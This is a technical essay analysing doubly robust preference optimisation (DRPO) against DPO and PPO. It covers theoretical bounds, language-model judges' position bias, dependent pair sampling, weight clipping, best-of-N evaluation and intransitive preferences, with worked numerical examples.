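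The printed algorithm differs from the theory in two small ways. First, it differentiates the penalty with the fresh responses held fixed, which gives, on average, the gradient of KL(μ̂ ‖ π) instead of KL(π ‖ μ̂). The two divergences are nearly equal while the policy stays close to the anchor, but not when it moves far away. Second, the loss keeps a factor of ½ that the doubled dataset already accounts for. This halves the preference term relative to the penalty, so a β of 0.04 acts like 0.08 in the original objective.

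### The comparison with PPO and DPO

Xu and colleagues also compare DRPO with its competitors on the competitors' own ground, where the Bradley–Terry model holds with a true reward r*. Success now means a small gap in average reward between the best policy and the trained one. They assume bounded rewards and a policy class that contains the best policy. Write E_r for the error in the estimated reward and E_μ for the relative error in the reference policy, ‖μ̂/μ − 1‖. Leaving out the smaller v/n term, the bounds are of the following order:

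| Method | Bound on the reward lost |
|---|---|
| PPO | β + √(v/n) + E_r |
| DPO | exp(−c/β) + √(v/n)/β + E_μ |
| DRPO | β + √(v/n) + E_μ × E_r |

DRPO's bound on the reward lost follows from the one for total preference. No response is better than the best one, and bounded rewards keep the logistic curve's slope at or above a positive minimum, so a small loss in win rate implies a small loss in reward. But if reward gaps can reach 5, that minimum is 0.0066, and the bound on the reward lost can be 150 times the bound on the win rate lost.

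DPO's bound needs stronger assumptions. The policy class must be able to express r* exactly through DPO's implicit reward. For every prompt, the best response's reward must exceed the second-best's by at least c. Both μ and μ̂ must also give every response a probability of at least ε, which is a severe restriction for a language model because it allows at most 1/ε possible responses to a prompt.

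If both errors shrink like n^(−1/4), then with 10,000 records E_r and E_μ are each about 0.1 and their product is about 0.01 (ignoring constants), no larger than the sampling error. But PPO has a smaller bound than DRPO when E_μ exceeds 1, because the product is then larger than E_r. E_μ can exceed 1 because it is a relative error, for example if μ̂ often assigns whole responses several times their true probability.

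Xu and colleagues' treatment of DPO is more questionable, because they count any difference between its reference policy and the sampling policy as an error. The reference policy in the DPO loss is only the policy that the penalty keeps the trained policy close to. It needn't have generated the data, and the developer may have chosen it deliberately. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy class is flexible enough, DPO converges to the optimum of the penalized objective for whichever reference policy the developer chose.

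The theorem measures reward without the penalty, so for a fixed β a bad anchor lowers the trained policy's reward, whatever the developer intended. This effect disappears as β shrinks, but the theorem's E_μ term doesn't. Suppose a prompt has two responses with a true reward gap of 1, and the sampling policy produces them equally often. The table shows how often the trained policy gives the worse response, with unlimited data, a flexible policy class and, for DRPO, a correct preference model. The "bad" anchor favours the worse response by 9 to 1.

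| β | DPO, matching anchor | DPO, bad anchor | DRPO, matching anchor | DRPO, bad anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 77% | 44% | 88% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 14% | 28% | 78% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.04% | 9% | 47% |
| 0.04 | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 0.3% | 2.7% |

Because the reward gap is 1, these percentages are also the average reward lost. A bad anchor hurts both methods at a fixed β, and the harm vanishes for both as β goes to zero. The same β isn't equally strong in the two methods, because the rewards differ by 1 but the win rates by only 0.23. DRPO's bound includes the anchor's effect in the β term, which vanishes, while DPO's bound includes it in E_μ, which stays constant.

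The constant comes from one step in the proof. Xu and colleagues first show that a wrong reference policy shifts DPO's fitted reward by an amount proportional to β × E_μ, which vanishes as β goes to zero. They then bound the resulting change in the response probabilities by the reward error divided by β, which cancels the improvement. This bound doesn't use their assumption that the best response leads by at least c. Once β × E_μ is small compared with c, the best response stays on top and receives almost all the probability, whichever reference policy the developer used. Their preferred setting for DPO has β of order 1/log n, so β does go to zero in the comparison.

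### Whether the bounds are tight

All three formulas are upper bounds, and a smaller upper bound doesn't prove that the loss is smaller. Proving that DRPO beats DPO requires an upper bound for DRPO and a lower bound for DPO. Xu and colleagues argue in an appendix that the competitors' bounds are tight. They set aside the penalty terms, which a small β can make negligible, and make separate arguments for the sampling error and the error from the auxiliary models.

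They state that the sampling error in their bounds matches known lower bounds from *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024). That work covers rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to normalization. For the two-stage method with an exact optimizer, Nika and colleagues find a sampling error of order √(d_R/n), which depends on n in the same way as the PPO bound. For DPO, they find an error of order d_P/(βn). At a fixed β, this falls like 1/n, faster than the √(v/n)/β in the DPO bound, so the two don't match in that setting.

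In the same results, Nika and colleagues let the anchor, or reference policy, be any fixed policy, and their DPO bound has no separate term for a wrong choice. The reference policy enters the bound through β times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference. With β of order √(d_P/n), the whole bound shrinks at that rate, and a poor reference policy only makes the constant larger.

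Xu and colleagues assert, without a derivation, that a constant discrepancy in the reference policy leaves DPO with a constant loss of reward. The claim is often true at a fixed β, but in that case even a matching anchor leaves a constant loss, as the table shows. When β goes to zero, the two-response example contradicts the claim.

They also state that PPO's loss can grow linearly with the error in the reward coefficients, for example with linear rewards and normally distributed prompts. But if the reward gap between two responses is linear in such prompt features, a policy that always picks the response with the higher estimated reward picks wrongly only where the true gap is small, so its loss grows with the square of the error. Doubling the angle between the true and estimated coefficients from 10 to 20 degrees roughly quadruples the loss. The loss does grow linearly in other settings,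 for instance when many prompts have a reward gap about as large as the estimation error.

The appendix therefore doesn't answer the objection about DPO. The problem is harder to see in the slides, where Xu and colleagues reduce DPO's bound to n^(−1/2) plus the reference-policy error, without β.

The practical worry behind the theorem is still reasonable, because β is above zero in practice. Two language models can easily differ by 0.2 per token in log-probability, which adds up to 20 over a 100-token response. At β = 0.1, that difference shifts DPO's implicit reward by 2, enough to outweigh many real differences in quality. Published DRPO has the same problem, because its penalty also uses μ̂. But its estimator doesn't require the anchor to be the sampling policy. A developer could keep μ̂ in the importance weights and choose a different model, α, for the penalty. The bound on total preference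 would still hold as long as α covers the best policy.

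## Conditions that pairwise data add

Besides one correct model, DRPO's guarantee requires four conditions: swapping two responses changes the preference model's probability from p to 1 − p, both logged responses are independent draws from the same policy, that policy can produce any response the trained policy can, and no record is missing because of its label. The last two conditions also apply when each response has its own score, but they are harder to meet with pairs. If any of the four fails, the estimate can converge to the wrong win rate even if the developer knows the sampling policy exactly.

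### Judges whose two answers don't sum to 1

A preference model should satisfy ĝ(y, z) + ĝ(z, y) = 1 for every pair. A Bradley–Terry model always does, because σ(d) + σ(−d) = 1. A language model used as a judge may violate this condition, because its output may depend on which response comes first.

Without this symmetry, the two halves of DRPO's correction no longer match. With correct propensities, the expected correction is

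Σ π(y) μ(z) × {g*(y, z) − ½ [ĝ(y, z) + 1 − ĝ(z, y)]}.

The direct part contributes Σ π(y) μ(z) ĝ(y, z), so the estimate converges to

p*(π) + ½ × average of [ĝ(y, z) + ĝ(z, y) − 1], over y from π and z from μ.

The error is half the average amount by which the sum of the judge's two answers exceeds 1. If the answers sum to 1.2, the error is 0.10, which would raise the 0.583 in the A, B, C example to 0.683. Xu and colleagues don't list symmetry among the assumptions of their theorem, and their test of double robustness couldn't have revealed the problem because its deliberately wrong preference model returned uniformly random numbers, two of which sum to 1 on average.

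An excess that is the same for every pair doesn't affect training, because it raises every policy's estimate equally. In practice the excess varies. Suppose a judge adds 0.41 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. For two equally good responses, the probabilities that each wins when shown first sum to 1.20, but for a reward gap of 2 they sum to only 1.09. The estimate for a policy that matches its opponent rises by 10 percentage points, while the estimate for a policy that is better by 2 rises by about 4, so the estimates understate the difference between the two policies.

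Some judges have a much larger bias than this. In *BayesJudge*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of summaries to three language models in both orders. The table counts the pairs on which a judge picked the same slot both times. In the paper's model, a bias of β raises the judge's log-odds of picking the first slot by 2β. The last column gives the error that β causes in a DRPO estimate when all responses are equally good, leaving out ties.

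| Judge | First slot twice | Second slot twice | β | Error in the win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.11 | −0.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −0.57 | −0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | −2.35 | −0.49 |

With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the preference model, a policy that truly wins half the time would appear to win almost never.

The direction of the bias isn't consistent across tasks. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response on 21 of 29 questions, whereas on summaries it favoured the second. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first on 17 of the 29, which is within chance. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, tested eight judges under two conditions. Only GPT-5.4 had no detectable order effect in either condition. Most of the others leaned towards the version labelled B, but Llama 4 Maverick leaned towards A.

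Position effects can also be small. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) found that, across 15,000 rankings of five responses each, a response's chance of being ranked first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its position, compared with 20% if position had no effect. Because the size of the effect varies, a developer has to measure it for the judge, prompt and task at hand, or remove it without measuring it.

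The developer can remove this bias by querying the judge in both orders and using ½ [ĝ(y, z) + 1 − ĝ(z, y)], which is symmetric for any judge. Choosing the order at random for each call also works, because the estimator is linear in ĝ. This takes half as many calls but adds noise. The swapped records in DRPO's training code also cancel the bias as long as the weights are right, because the code evaluates ĝ separately on each copy. Reusing 1 − ĝ from the original order would save a call but bring the bias back.

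A symmetric judge can still be uninformative. If it picks the second slot in both orders, its average is ½ whichever response is better, and the estimate's accuracy depends entirely on the weights.

### Pairs that aren't independent draws

Weighting one response at a time, as DRPO does, fails if the two responses depend on each other or come from different models.

Responses from different models are easier to handle if the developer has recorded which model wrote each one. Suppose Y₁ comes from μ₁ and Y₂ from μ₂, independently. Dividing π(Y₁) by μ₁(Y₁) and π(Y₂) by μ₂(Y₂) in DRPO's formula restores the guarantee, and the estimate becomes the win rate against an even mixture of the two models. Fitting one model μ̂ to all the responses doesn't work, even if it reproduces the mixture perfectly, because every logged pair has one response from each model, while two independent draws from the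 mixture would come from the same model half the time.

Dependence is harder to handle, and common ways of building datasets create it. *DCRM* (2025) describes the conventional method, in which a reward model scores several responses and the developer pairs the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. One variant also requires the two responses to come from different models.

Suppose a developer draws three responses from μ in the A, B, C example, a scorer ranks A above B above C, and human raters compare only the highest- and lowest-ranked responses. A–C pairs then make up 39% of the log, compared with 20% for independent draws. The table shows what the estimates converge to if the preference model again wrongly predicts an 88% chance that A beats C. The true win rate against μ is 0.583.

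| Weights based on | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| the true sampling policy μ | 0.656 | 0.498 |
| the frequency of each response in the log | 0.597 | 0.530 |
| the propensity of each pair | 0.583 | 0.583 |

In the top row, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.085 even though the developer knows μ exactly, while the direct method is off by 0.068 on the same log. The correction subtracts too much because the log over-represents the pairs on which the preference model errs. A correct preference model would not cause this over-subtraction, since its residuals average zero, but the estimate would then be 0.574, which is the win rate against the logged responses instead of against μ.

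The last row uses the pair propensity ρ(y, z), the probability that y appears first and z second in a record. With ν for the opponent policy, the correction becomes

½ × [π(Y₁) ν(Y₂) − π(Y₂) ν(Y₁)] / ρ(Y₁, Y₂) × [Z − ĝ(Y₁, Y₂)].

If both responses are independent draws from μ and ν = μ, this reduces to DRPO's ½ [w(Y₁) − w(Y₂)] times the residual. Otherwise the logged responses are not a sample from the opponent, so the direct part has to change too, and the developer has to draw opponent responses separately.

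Pair propensities are manageable when the items are whole models instead of texts. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* defines its propensity as the probability that raters compare a given pair of models on a given prompt, and 20 models make only 190 pairs. Pairs of texts are too numerous for that, but a developer who knows the selection rule can calculate their propensities. For the best and worst of N candidates, with no tied scores and a random display order, the pair propensity is

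ρ(y, z) = μ(y) μ(z) × [N(N − 1)/2] × Δ^(N−2),

where Δ is the difference between the two responses' percentile ranks under μ. With N = 4, a pair 90 percentiles apart is 4.9 times as common as under independent draws, and a pair 10 percentiles apart is 0.06 times as common. The second kind of pair needs an extra weight of about 17, and the factor has no upper limit as the ranks approach each other. If the developer instead picks 20% of the pairs at random, the extra weight can never exceed 5.

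### Weights from ranks

The same use of ranks can supply weights when response probabilities are unknown. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* considers a developer who can sample from a model through an API but can't see its probabilities. The target is the best-of-N policy, which draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The log has one response per prompt with a numerical reward, such as whether the answer was correct.

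Let F be the chance that a fresh response scores no higher than the logged one, and F⁻ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The weight is then

w = (F^N − (F⁻)^N) / (F − F⁻).

When repeated responses are rare, the weight is close to N × F^(N−1), where F is the response's percentile written as a fraction. For N = 8, a response at the 90th percentile gets a weight of 3.8 and a median response gets 0.06. The weight depends only on the response's rank, which can be estimated from fresh samples.

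The paper's estimator, BoN-DR, draws one pool of fresh responses per prompt and uses it for both a direct part and a correction. The direct part predicts the reward of the winner in every group of N responses from the pool and averages the predictions. The correction multiplies the logged response's residual by a weight estimated from the same pool. Both parts are unbiased for any pool of at least N − 1 responses, so the estimator stays consistent however bad the reward predictions are and does not require the product of two model errors to converge to zero.

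The method works only if the developer can still sample from the model that produced the log, so an unannounced update to that model would break it. It is also for single scored responses. But if a preference log contains independent draws from the reference model, the same w can be used in DRPO's estimator to estimate the win rate of a best-of-N policy. For dependent pairs, the joint propensity has to be computed from ranks, as in the best-and-worst formula.

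The simulations used 4,096 records and an outcome model built to overrate a few rare, poor responses by 0.4. The score that selected the winners also overrated these responses. The table gives the bias and how often a nominal 95% confidence interval contained the true value.

| N | Estimator | Bias | Intervals containing the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Direct method | 0.049 | 0% |
| 8 | Weighting | 0.002 | 94.0% |
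| 8 | BoN-DR | 0.001 | 94.7% |
| 256 | Direct method | 0.369 | 0% |
| 256 | Weighting | 0.002 | 88.7% |
| 256 | BoN-DR | 0.003 | 94.0% |

BoN-DR's intervals were about half as wide as those from weighting at N = 8, but about a fifth wider at N = 256, because the outcome model was wrong about the responses selected at that larger N.

### Coverage and long responses

Long responses make the coverage condition hard to meet. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so small differences compound. If the trained policy gives each token 1.05 times its probability under the sampling policy, the weight is about 130 after 100 tokens. If the target reweights both responses in a pair by that much, the pair's weight is about 17,000.

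Longer responses reduce the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted records that would give the same precision) even when the two policies agree on average. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1, 10,000 records have an effective sample size of about 3,700 for 100-token responses and about 67 for 500-token responses.

Many systems sample only from the few most likely tokens at each step. A response containing any other token has no coverage because it can't enter the log, though the trained policy may produce it. The developer also has to compute propensities with the temperature and cut-offs that the system used, because the model's raw probabilities describe a different policy.

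Limiting the weights doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. In best-of-N evaluation, no weight can exceed N. But when *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* applied its estimator to grade-school mathematics problems, the effective sample size fell from 3,973 prompts at N = 1 to about 25 at N = 256. Across six combinations of language model and scorer, BoN-DR's root mean squared error at N = 256 ranged from 0.04 to 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for weighting. The direct method had the smallest error in all six, between 0.01 and 0.10, because its bias was modest and it had almost no variance. However, the direct method's intervals never contained the true value, and BoN-DR's nominal 95% intervals did so only 75% to 90% of the time.

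Such noise leads to bad decisions. For Qwen3.5-4B with the weaker scorer, every tested N above 1 lowered accuracy, but choosing the N with the highest BoN-DR estimate still picked a harmful N in 73% of runs. Requiring a positive lower confidence bound on the improvement cut this to 14%.

### What clipping costs

Clipped weights make the estimate depend on the preference model again, and the resulting bias has a simple formula. Let c(y) be the clipped version of the correct weight w(y), and write G*(y) and Ĝ(y) for the true and predicted win rates of response y against the opponent. With a symmetric preference model, the estimate converges to

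Σ π(y) Ĝ(y) + Σ μ(y) c(y) [G*(y) − Ĝ(y)].

Since π(y) = μ(y) w(y), subtracting the true value Σ π(y) G*(y) leaves

bias = Σ μ(y) × [w(y) − c(y)] × [Ĝ(y) − G*(y)].

Only clipped responses add bias, each in proportion to the weight it lost and to the preference model's error on it. In the A, B, C example with independent draws, A has a weight of 3 and the flawed preference model overstates its win rate by 0.14. Capping weights at 2.5 gives a bias of 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.14 = 0.014, so the estimate converges to 0.597. A cap of 1 gives 0.639, and removing the correction gives 0.662, the same as the direct method.

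Clipping removes much more of the correction when responses are long. Over 100 tokens, a weight passes DRPO's upper limit of 2.5 once the average ratio per token exceeds 1.009. If a response's true weight is 130, clipping it to 2.5 leaves 98% of the preference model's error on that response uncorrected. The lower limit does little harm because it adds an error of at most 0.04 times the largest error in Ĝ.

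The cap on the weights affects exactly those responses that training has made much more likely, and more data doesn't reduce the clipping bias unless the cap rises too. A cap of √n would be enough for evaluating a fixed policy. The squared weights then average at most √n, so the variance is at most of order 1/√n, and the clipping bias vanishes as the cap grows. With 10,000 records the cap is 100, but a single record with that weight can move the average by up to 0.005, and training on such records could be unstable.

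### Labels that affect their own selection

If raters prefer y to z 60% of the time, but someone discards half of the records in which y lost, then 60 wins and 20 losses for y remain from every 100 comparisons, so raters appear to prefer y 75% of the time.

As with single scores, both parts of the estimator then fail together. A preference model fitted to these data estimates a win rate of 75%. Knowing that 80% of comparisons of y with z are retained doesn't help, because dividing by 0.8 changes the pair's weight but not its 75% share of wins. Even if a developer starts with a correct preference model from elsewhere, its prediction of 60% leaves an average residual of 0.15 on the retained records, and the correction moves the estimate away from the truth.

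Ordinary quality control can bias preference data. Suppose three raters label each pair and the developer keeps only unanimous pairs. If each rater independently prefers y to z with probability 0.6, all three prefer y 21.6% of the time and all three prefer z 6.4% of the time, so y is preferred in 77% of the retained pairs. Dropping records in which the rater disagrees with a reward model causes a larger bias. If the reward model favours y, then y is preferred in 100% of the remaining records.

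Choosing pairs before anyone labels them does not cause this problem if the choice depends only on recorded information and every relevant pair has some chance of selection. For example, a developer may send raters the pairs with the most uncertain predictions and correct for this selection with the pair propensities.

A developer can undo a filter that has already acted on the labels if they know how often it kept wins and how often it kept losses. In the opening example, the filter kept every win and kept each loss with probability 0.5, so counting each remaining loss twice gives 60 wins and 40 losses again. This can't work if the filter removed all the wins or all the losses.

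If the developer knows only that the filter kept all the wins and dropped at most half the losses, a 75% win rate in the retained data means the true preference could be anywhere from 60% to 75%. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* warns that debiasing alone can't remove the bias from label-dependent selection, and suggests reporting such ranges in future work.

In many datasets, a score determines the preference labels, so there is no rater who could disagree. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) generates several responses per prompt, scores them with a reward model and picks seven: the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring, and those closest to the mean and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. In each of the 21 resulting pairs, the higher-scoring response counts as preferred. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that when the same score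 both selects and labels the pairs, training a Bradley–Terry reward on best-versus-random or best-versus-worst pairs simply widens the reward margins, and the two schemes differ only in which pairs they compare.

If g* means the scorer's preference, this selection is harmless, because the score depends only on the prompt and the response. DRPO could then estimate how often the scorer would prefer the trained policy's responses. If g* means what people prefer, the log contains no human preference labels, and neither weights nor a preference model trained on the log can replace them.

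## Wrong link functions and intransitive preferences

DRPO can estimate a win rate without a Bradley–Terry reward, but how useful that win rate is depends on how the Bradley–Terry model fails. If raters follow a hidden reward and only the link function is wrong, the response with the higher reward is still more likely to win a comparison. If preferences form a cycle, no reward function can represent them, and the policy with the highest win rate depends on the opponent. Even then, a Bradley–Terry reward is still of some use as an outcome model for DRPO's target.

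### A hidden reward with the wrong link

Suppose g*(x, y, y′) = Φ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where the link Φ is strictly increasing but not logistic. Raising the reward of y raises the probability that it is preferred to any other response, so the response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate against any opponent. A Bradley–Terry fit also ranks this response first if the fitted reward can take any value for each response and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same policy, because the fit then ranks responses by their win rate against that policy.

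Other ways of choosing pairs can reverse the order. For example, suppose the link is the earlier ¼ + ½σ(gap), which arises when half the raters are indifferent, and four responses P, Q, R and S have rewards 3, 2.8, 1.4 and 0. If raters compare only P with S, Q with R, and R with S, the Bradley–Terry fit puts P 0.98 above S and Q 1.25 above S, so it ranks Q above P. This happens because the link shrinks the one large gap between P and S proportionally more than the two moderate gaps that add up to the gap between Q and S.

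With a KL penalty, the sizes of the gaps matter as well as their order. Suppose there are two equally common prompts, each with two responses that the anchor policy produces equally often. The better response leads by 1 on one prompt and by 6 on the other, and the link is the same as before. The table compares three policies whose average KL divergence from the anchor is 0.2.

| What the policy maximizes | Better response, gap of 1 | Better response, gap of 6 | Average reward |
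|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 59% | 91% | 3.02 |
| Bradley–Terry reward | 70% | 88% | 2.98 |
| Win rate against the anchor | 71% | 87% | 2.97 |

Raters prefer the better response 62% of the time on one prompt and 75% on the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these rates imply reward gaps of 0.47 and 1.09, so the policy uses too much of its divergence on the prompt where less reward is at stake. The loss is small here compared with the anchor's reward of 1.75. For a developer who cares about win rate rather than reward, the last row gives the right policy.

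### Learning the policy without knowing the link

Kallus aims for the first row of that table without assuming a link. The argument in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* starts like the derivation of DPO. Let π* be the policy with the highest average reward within a KL budget. The reward gap between two responses is then β × t, where the budget determines β, and t is the difference between the responses' log-ratios of π* to α. Substituting this into the preference function gives

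g* = Φ(β × t) = Ψ(t),

where Ψ is another unknown increasing function that absorbs β.

The probability of a label now depends on the prompt and the pair only through one number, t. Econometricians call this a single-index model. Any candidate policy implies an index for every pair, so a learner can look for the policy whose index best explains the labels under some increasing link.

When the link is unknown, preferences can't determine the scale of the rewards, because doubling every gap and stretching the link to match leaves the preferences unchanged. The developer instead uses the KL budget to set the scale, rescaling the index after training until the average divergence on a set of prompts equals the budget. For a language model, Kallus approximates the rescaled policy by mixing the next-token scores of the trained model and the anchor.

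The labels must also determine the relative sizes of the gaps, which they can do when prompts have at least three sufficiently varied responses. This is because the gap from A to C must equal the gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C, and only a proportional rescaling preserves all such sums. The two-prompt example has only two responses per prompt, so no learner could distinguish gaps of 1 and 6 from gaps of 1 and 2 without knowing the link.

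Kallus proposes three learners:

- **PSPO** finds the best increasing link for each candidate policy and chooses the policy with the highest resulting likelihood. Kallus proves that it converges to the right policy but not how fast.
- **OSPO** predicts the labels from each candidate's index by a smooth regression and plugs the predictions into the likelihood. Errors in this regression have only a second-order effect. The objective can't tell an index from its negative, so the developer fixes the sign afterwards by checking that the index correlates positively with the labels.
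- **RSPO** needs no link estimate. It compares pairs with other pairs and chooses the policy whose index is most often higher for a pair that the first response won than for a pair that it lost.

For one fairly rich class of policies, the error bound shrinks like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Ignoring constants, these rates give 0.10 and 0.46 with 10,000 records. The theorems require a single link for all prompts and pairs, a policy class that contains π*, and data that cover the pairs the anchor would produce. Bounding policy error by index error also requires the anchor to give every response it can produce some minimum probability. This is as unrealistic for long texts as it was in the DPO bound.

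Kallus tested the learners on simulated labels from the link ½σ(4(u − s)) + ½σ(4(u + s)), where u is the reward gap and s controls the departure from the logistic curve. At s = 0, a gap of 1 gives the better response a 98% chance of winning. At s = 1.5, that chance falls to 56%, while a gap of 2 still gives 94%. Each of 1,000 runs trained a small neural network on 1,000 pairs, with ten possible responses per prompt. All methods did well at s = 0. As s grew, DPO's reward fell, while OSPO's was consistently the highest and PSPO's was lower but nearly constant. RSPO also deteriorated, because the version Kallus ran replaces the ranking objective with a logistic loss on pairs of pairs, which the theorem doesn't cover.

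A language-model experiment used the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, 5,000 prompts and an existing reward model as the true reward. DPO again performed worse as the link moved away from logistic, and Kallus's methods degraded less. This time the logistic version of RSPO was the most stable, while OSPO and PSPO were noisy. Because there were only four repetitions, Kallus asks readers to treat the result as qualitative. Both experiments used simulated labels, so they show how a wrong link affects these methods but don't measure how far real raters depart from the logistic link.

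### Why this method needs no weights, and why cycles defeat it

DRPO needs only one of its two models to be correct, whereas Kallus's method relies on the single-index model alone. If that model holds, the true index and link give the correct probability for every pair, so no other index and link can fit better, whichever pairs are logged. Reweighting the pairs is then unnecessary, provided that the data cover the relevant ones. The index depends on the anchor, but the developer chooses the anchor and knows its probabilities. The method can therefore be used without knowing how the logged pairs were selected.

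If the model fails, nothing else can correct the result. OSPO's second-order sensitivity doesn't help when no reward exists, because it concerns small errors in the link estimate. Kallus considers a milder failure, in which a reward exists but the policy class doesn't contain π*. Each learner should then approach its own best approximation, but these approximations can differ, and none is necessarily the closest policy to π*.

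No reward index can represent a preference cycle, because the gaps from A to B, from B to C and from C back to A always sum to zero and so can't all be positive. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 80% of the time, and raters compare the three pairs equally often. PSPO's best fit then matches one pair exactly and predicts 50% for the other two. Three orderings fit equally well, each with a different response on top, so which response the policy favours depends on sampling noise.

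Preferences without a cycle can also be inconsistent with every increasing link. In the original A, B, C example, A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 60% of the time. Under any increasing link, A would have to beat C at least 73% of the time, because the reward gap between them is larger. Statisticians call this requirement strong stochastic transitivity.

The log-odds of these preferences split into a reward part and a part that runs around the cycle:

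| Pair | Log-odds | Reward part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.00 | 0.47 | +0.53 |
| B over C | 1.00 | 0.47 | +0.53 |
| A over C | 0.41 | 0.94 | −0.53 |

The cyclic part is substantial but doesn't outweigh the reward gap between A and C, so most raters still prefer A to C. Singh and Davidov (2026) also note in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that detecting a cyclic part shows that the reward model doesn't fit, but not that the preferences are intransitive. A Bradley–Terry fit also doesn't recover the reward part exactly. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) points out that even a balanced design doesn't guarantee exact recovery from win–loss data. This is why equal pair counts gave the earlier gap of 0.46 instead of 0.47.

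Kallus discusses a weaker model that would allow these preferences. It requires only that the response with the higher reward win more than half the time, and lets the link vary from pair to pair. But under this model, the data determine little more than the order of the responses, which generally isn't enough to find the best policy within a KL budget.

### With a cycle, the best policy depends on the opponent

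A policy's win rate is well defined even for the 80% cycle. Suppose the opponent policy produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Counting C against itself as 0.5, the win rate of C is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.62. The table adds a second opponent that favours B instead.

| Opponent's probabilities for A, B, C | Win rate of A | Win rate of B | Win rate of C | Best response |
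|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.62 | C |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | A |

C is the best response to the first opponent because that opponent mostly answers A. Yet raters prefer B to C 80% of the time. With perfect estimates, β = 0.04 and the first opponent as both anchor and sampling policy, DRPO's objective produces a policy that answers C 87% of the time. This policy beats the first opponent in 60% of comparisons, but a policy that always answers B would beat the DRPO policy in 72%.

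If the developer repeatedly replaces the opponent with the newly trained policy and retrains with little regularization, the favoured response cycles from C to B to A and back to C, even if every estimate is consistent. The doubly robust guarantee covers the win rate against a specified opponent but provides no basis for choosing that opponent.

If preferences come from a hidden reward, the response with the highest reward is the best answer to every opponent, so this problem doesn't arise for a policy that is free to give that response to every prompt. The choice of opponent then affects only how policies trade off responses under a penalty or within a limited policy class.

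### Win rates that a Bradley–Terry fit gets right

No Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce a cycle, but the outcome half of double robustness can still hold for DRPO's target, even when the weights are wrong, if each response has its own free reward and the log contains independent pairs from the opponent policy.

The reason lies in the first-order conditions of the fit, which *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023) derives for general comparison models. Let n(y, z) be the number of comparisons between y and z. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to r(y) to zero gives, for every response y,

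Σ n(y, z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = number of comparisons that y won, summing over all other responses z.

The fitted model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each response as the log contains. The fit uses nothing from the labels except these win totals, which *Wilks' theorems in the β-model* (2022) describes as the model's sufficient statistics.

If both responses in each pair are independent draws from μ, n(y, z) grows in proportion to μ(y)μ(z). Dividing the condition by μ(y) then gives the earlier result on Borda scores, that in the limit the fit reproduces every response's win rate against μ. A policy's total preference is an average of these win rates, so the direct method estimates it correctly for every policy the log covers.

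For the 80% cycle, when A, B and C are sampled with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the fitted reward is 0.50 higher for C than for A, and 0.50 higher for A than for B.

| Quantity | True value | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 80% | 62% |
| B beats C | 80% | 27% |
| C beats A | 80% | 62% |
| Win rate of A against μ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Win rate of B against μ | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Win rate of C against μ | 0.62 | 0.62 |

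The model misjudges all three pairs and reverses one of them, but the errors cancel in each win rate.

The cancellation depends on how often each pair appears in the log. If raters compare the three pairs equally often, every response wins half its comparisons, so the fitted rewards are all equal and the direct method estimates 0.50 for C instead of 0.62. Independent draws from μ would produce the pairs A–B, B–C and C–A in the ratio 3:1:3. Weighting the records by the correct pair propensities restores this ratio, and the fit again estimates 0.62 for C.

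This weighted fit is itself doubly robust for the win rate. With the right weights, it reproduces every response's win rate even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If the model holds, the fit converges to the true reward under any weights that keep the responses connected through comparisons. However, the fit needs a free reward parameter for every response, and language data has too few comparisons per response to estimate them. Most long responses appear in the log only once, and a response that won its only comparison would get an infinite reward.

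### Rewards that share parameters

A real reward model has to generalize across responses. Suppose that r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of features and θ a list of coefficients. The fit now satisfies one condition per feature instead of one per response. In the limit, the average over records of

[Z − ĝ(x, Y₁, Y₂)] × [φ(x, Y₁) − φ(x, Y₂)]

is zero for every feature. DRPO's correction is the average of the same residual multiplied by ½ [w(x, Y₁) − w(x, Y₂)]. If the importance weight is a linear combination of the features,

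w(x, y) = c · φ(x, y) + b(x),

then b(x) drops out of the difference and the correction averages to zero. The direct method has no bias in that case, so the Bradley–Terry fit suffices although the model is wrong. The developer doesn't even have to know the weights, as long as they lie in the span of the features. A free reward for each response is the special case with one indicator feature per response, whose span contains every possible weight.

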